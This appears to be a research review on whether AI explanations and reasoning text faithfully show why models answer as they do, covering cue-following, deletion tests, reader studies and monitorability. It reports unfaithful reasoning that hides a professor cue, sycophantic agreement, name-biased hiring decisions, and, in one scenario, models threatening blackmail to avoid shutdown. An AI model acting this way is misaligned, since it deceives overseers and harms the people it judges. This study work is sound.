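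Such tools had worked in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden behaviour and auditors had to find it. For instance, a secret word may show up in the activations even though it never appears in the conversation. In the randomNum case, however, the parameter names were in the prompt, and the predictor needed to know whether they mattered.

The result covers only tools that read activations, and some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. For everyday behaviour, running the experiment is also the simplest option. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, and anyone who can run the model can do one. The tools would be more valuable where no simple edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those cases, but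 not proof that the tools fail in them.

### Training models to give better explanations

If researchers can score an explanation by how well it predicts a model's behaviour, they can also train models to get higher scores. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes this kind of training. Its example is a model that explains that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate explanation of it shows when the model will refuse too much or too little.

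Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen 3 models in this way. They worked with reasoning text, which people often read as an account of how a model reached its answer. In their main experiments, they added a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The training then had four steps:

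1. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
2. Another AI reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the other AI predicts correctly, or gives up after ten attempts.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the successful versions and less likely to write the others.

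The researchers measured how well a reader could tell whether the cue had changed the answer:

score = √(share of cue-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)

On a dataset of logic questions about pairs of sentences, detection rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. With false alarms at 3%, the score is √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92, or 92 points. The typical improvement across the datasets was about 35 points. Telling an untrained model exactly how the test worked also helped, but that model still scored 25 points lower than a trained one.

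In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and gave moral reasons. After training, it wrote that eating the donut would usually be considered unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to fit her view. It gave the same answer both times, but after training a reader could see that her opinion had decided it.

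The improvement carried over to new cues of the same kind and to new datasets, but not to cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen 3 235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one.

Similar training raised prediction accuracy by only about two points on ordinary related questions without cues. On two of the four main datasets, this gain came from the models answering more consistently rather than from better reasoning text. Hase and Potts had to train separately for cues and for ordinary questions because improvement on one did not transfer to the other. A model that has learned to mention a professor's opinion may therefore still explain an ordinary decision poorly.

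Karvonen and colleagues used data from CHIVE to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on a simpler task, answering yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. This led to wider improvements. Both models did better on new conversations, including ones from a different source, and on planted cues not used in training. They performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the conversation.

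A yes-or-no answer is useful only to someone who already suspects a cause. Training the same models to explain their behaviour freely helped the larger model correctly name the cause on the planted cues 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the smaller one did not improve. On other conversations, the new explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

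Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have an advantage in learning about themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This does not necessarily conflict with the small advantage for self-explanations in the study of 18 models. In that study, the outside model was given only one case and one answer, while in Karvonen's it was trained on the same examples as the model it was predicting. Training on enough of another model's behaviour may be able to make up for any advantage that model has in predicting itself.

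## The reasoning text of language models

Many language models now write out a long series of steps before they answer. This reasoning text becomes part of the model's input as it produces each further word, so it can affect the answer, unlike an explanation the model gives afterwards. A reader might therefore hope to follow it like the path through a decision tree.

*State over Tokens* (2025) warns against treating a model's reasoning text as a description of its computation. The text carries the state of the computation from one round to the next, and it can do this even if the plain meaning a person reads in it describes the computation poorly. Training doesn't fix this because, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out, developers reward steps that lead to a correct answer, which doesn't force the steps to be a valid derivation of it.

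### Can readers tell which sentence led to which?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested readers directly in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They reasoned that someone who understands how a model reached its answer must at least know which earlier sentences shaped the later ones. They counted one sentence as a cause of a later one if deleting it changed the later one's meaning, and found such causes in four steps:

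1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 each solved 15 simple word problems, which gave 30 reasoning texts.
2. The researchers picked a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving everything else before the target in place.
3. The model wrote the target sentence again. Its settings always gave the same output for the same input, so any change had to come from the deletion.
4. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change. The researchers set aside the cases in between.

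Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a problem, the reasoning up to the target sentence, and four marked candidates, exactly one of which was a cause. As a hint, participants also saw the start of the new sentence produced after that cause was removed.

They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best score was 48% and the worst 12%. People with a technical education or previous experience of reasoning texts did no better, and answers that took longer were no more accurate.

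Pooling the answers helped only a little. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right on ten of them (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of right answers out of 25 gives that figure. Random choices would get at least ten right about 7% of the time, so the majority's advantage over guessing is uncertain.

Scores differed more between the two models than between any two groups of readers. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that something in that model's texts drew readers to the wrong sentences. But each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, so a few unusual questions could account for much of the gap.

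### The sprint example

In one question, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. These were the candidates:

| Option | Content of the sentence |
|---|---|
| A | James is doing sprints |
| B | He runs three sprints three times a week, each of 60 metres |
| C | "let me break this down step by step" |
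| D | The model will start with the components |

The correct answer is C. When the researchers deleted C, the next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find" instead of restating the length of a sprint. B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres, but deleting it made no such difference, probably because the model still had the number from the problem itself.

A phrase that reads like filler can strongly affect a model's answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) took 20 reasoning texts on hard mathematics problems and had the model finish each one 100 times from every sentence onwards. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answer more than calculations did. The answer may depend on a calculation, but an earlier sentence has often already determined that the model will do that calculation.

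James's total is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres whichever sentence comes next. Both models could solve all 15 problems, and the deletion test measured changes in one sentence, not in the answer. Sentence C determined when the model would restate a fact, and someone who missed that may still have understood where the 540 came from.

### What the deletion test misses and what it picks up

Another question shows how repetition in a text can affect the test's result. Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence works out Charleston's sheep as 4 times 20. Most people chose the sentence with the "four times" fact. The test marked them wrong because its answer was the sentence giving Seattle's 20 sheep. But the model had restated the "four times" fact just before the target, so deleting the earlier mention removed no information. The restatement couldn't be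 an option because the test never deletes the sentence immediately before the target, since the model would simply write it again.

Deleting text can also reveal effects of style. In a problem about discounted glasses, the model reaches the correct total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most people traced this doubt to the calculation of the discounted price, but the cause was the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without that remark, the model went on to state the total. Perhaps a chatty opening makes chatty interruptions more likely. This supports Levy and colleagues' argument that models use language by different rules from people, but it is weaker evidence that readers misunderstood how the model arrived at $64.

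*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader objection to studying a single text, because a model could have written many others and often brings a deleted idea back a few sentences later. The researchers therefore had models repeatedly rewrite the text from the deleted sentence onwards, and compared the outcomes when the idea never returned. In one scenario, which had led models to threaten blackmail to avoid being shut down, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds of removal, and losing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. Most readers would surely take the survival sentences for the motive, so this method also gives reason to distrust a natural reading, although the researchers didn't test any readers.

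The answers used to score readers depend on how a sentence's influence is measured, so a reader who scores poorly under one method might score better under another. Bogdan and colleagues compared their rewriting method with one that stops later words from drawing on a chosen sentence. Both estimate how strongly one sentence affects another, but their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.20. They attribute part of the difference to indirect effects, which rewriting also captures.

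People who fail to trace these links may still be able to predict the model. Participants could probably have said that the model would answer 540, or 1,080 if the sprints were twice as long, but the test didn't measure this. In the study of 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped AI predictors more than the raw reasoning text did. There is no comparable figure for the people in the deletion test. That test also had no human-written texts for comparison, so readers might do just as badly with another person's working.

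### Texts that train models well and read badly

If the plain meaning of the steps matters less for a model's performance than for a reader's understanding, the reasoning text that works best for the model may not suit the reader. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) examined this in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They trained four small language models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. The training examples came with one of four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's own text, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or a short derivation that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

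DeepSeek-R1's own text produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's derivations, which were correct by construction, were among the least effective.

A hundred people then rated five examples each on a scale from 1 to 5, with 25 people for each kind of reasoning:

| Reasoning shown | Could follow each step | No major gaps | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own text | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
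| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Program's derivation | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

Participants rated the text that was most useful for training as the hardest to read, but they did not have to predict or explain anything. One statement they rated was that the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The program's derivations scored highest on this statement, at 4.86, although no language model had written them, so the ratings measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

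OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already show users what appears to be a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

### Attempts to make the text easier to use

A reasoning text can run to thousands of words, which makes it hard to follow. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to divide DeepSeek-R1's text into phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. Each phase gets a short summary, and users can click through to the original sentences. The program has two versions, one showing the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

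Eighteen people used the raw text and both displays, each for a different problem.

| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of people's summaries, 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
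| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The large improvement in the second row means little, because the displays showed the share of each phase. They also contained ready-made summaries, which may have helped people write their own. The problems were easy, so people's judgments of the answer had no room to improve. People still found the work less demanding with the blocks, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the displays to the raw text.

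Some participants also noticed something they had missed in the raw text. On a reading question, 88% of the steps were in the checking phase, and one participant said the model had solved all three problems before that phase began.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) used a worked example to teach an ordinary language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write its reasoning in self-contained steps, each with a goal, its premises and a partial result. Users could click on a premise to see where it came from. If they found a mistake, they could correct that step, and the model redid the rest.

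The analysis covers 80 people, who each checked four solutions to word problems. Two solutions were right and two were wrong.

| Measure | New format (37 people) | Standard steps (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right with the user's feedback | 36% | 60% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. People thought the new format helped them, but they were no better at judging the solutions, and possibly worse. The last row covers only the 13 people with the new format and the 24 with the standard one who correctly spotted at least one mistake. The new solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefits.

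People have found more errors in a model's reasoning when it was presented interactively. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that people detected 73.5% of errors in standard step-by-step text, 80.6% in an interactive version of the text and 85.6% in an interactive graph.

Structure doesn't always help, though. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 people. People located a planted error 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% of the time when the text first set out a plan and then carried it out. They also raised more false alarms in the planned format (19.2%, against 7.7%). Each format received at most 50 of these judgments, so the percentages are rough. The planned format was still the most popular, by 13 votes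 to 11.

### Checking an argument and learning why the model gave its answer

Most of these experiments measured whether people can find mistakes, which is different from knowing what produced the answer. Suppose the bank's language model writes that the woman's debt is a third of her income and that this is too much. She can check the division and compare the limit with the bank's policy. If both are right, the argument is sound, but the model might still have refused her because of her postcode.

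Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and collected 40 reasoning texts that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the remark, gave the model the beginning of each text and let it continue. The more of the text they kept, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, and in most texts the rise was gradual. The remark had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall. With the remark present, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. A careful reader could have found the weak points in such an argument, but could not have traced them to the remark from any single sentence.

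Readers are relatively bad at noticing when a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people detected contradictions and invented facts in a model's reasoning much more readily than missing steps. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

A readable text may still contain little information about the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility and coverage separately. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Both scores can be high for a text that doesn't mention the professor, because the text can give a complete argument for an answer that the model chose for another reason.

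Readers may sense that reasoning text does not fully show how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answer, which was wrong half of the time. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation or none. People who saw the full reasoning text accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the solution. Palod and colleagues conclude that such texts persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their accuracy figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed, at about 55% with the full text and 53% with only the solution. The full text may therefore have helped people judge the answer a little better, though the groups were small. Yet participants rated reasoning texts and their summaries lowest for showing how the model had reached its answer.

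Comparing many reasoning texts can reveal influences on a decision that are not visible in a single text. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, using the same CV under different names, and collected 500 reasoning texts for each version. Certain remarks, such as that the applicant was overqualified, made a refusal more likely. The model made such remarks at different rates depending on whether the name suggested a Black woman or a White man, and these differences accounted for about three quarters of the name's effect on the decision. An applicant who read only her own text would have seen an ordinary comment about her experience and could not have known that its likelihood depended on her name.
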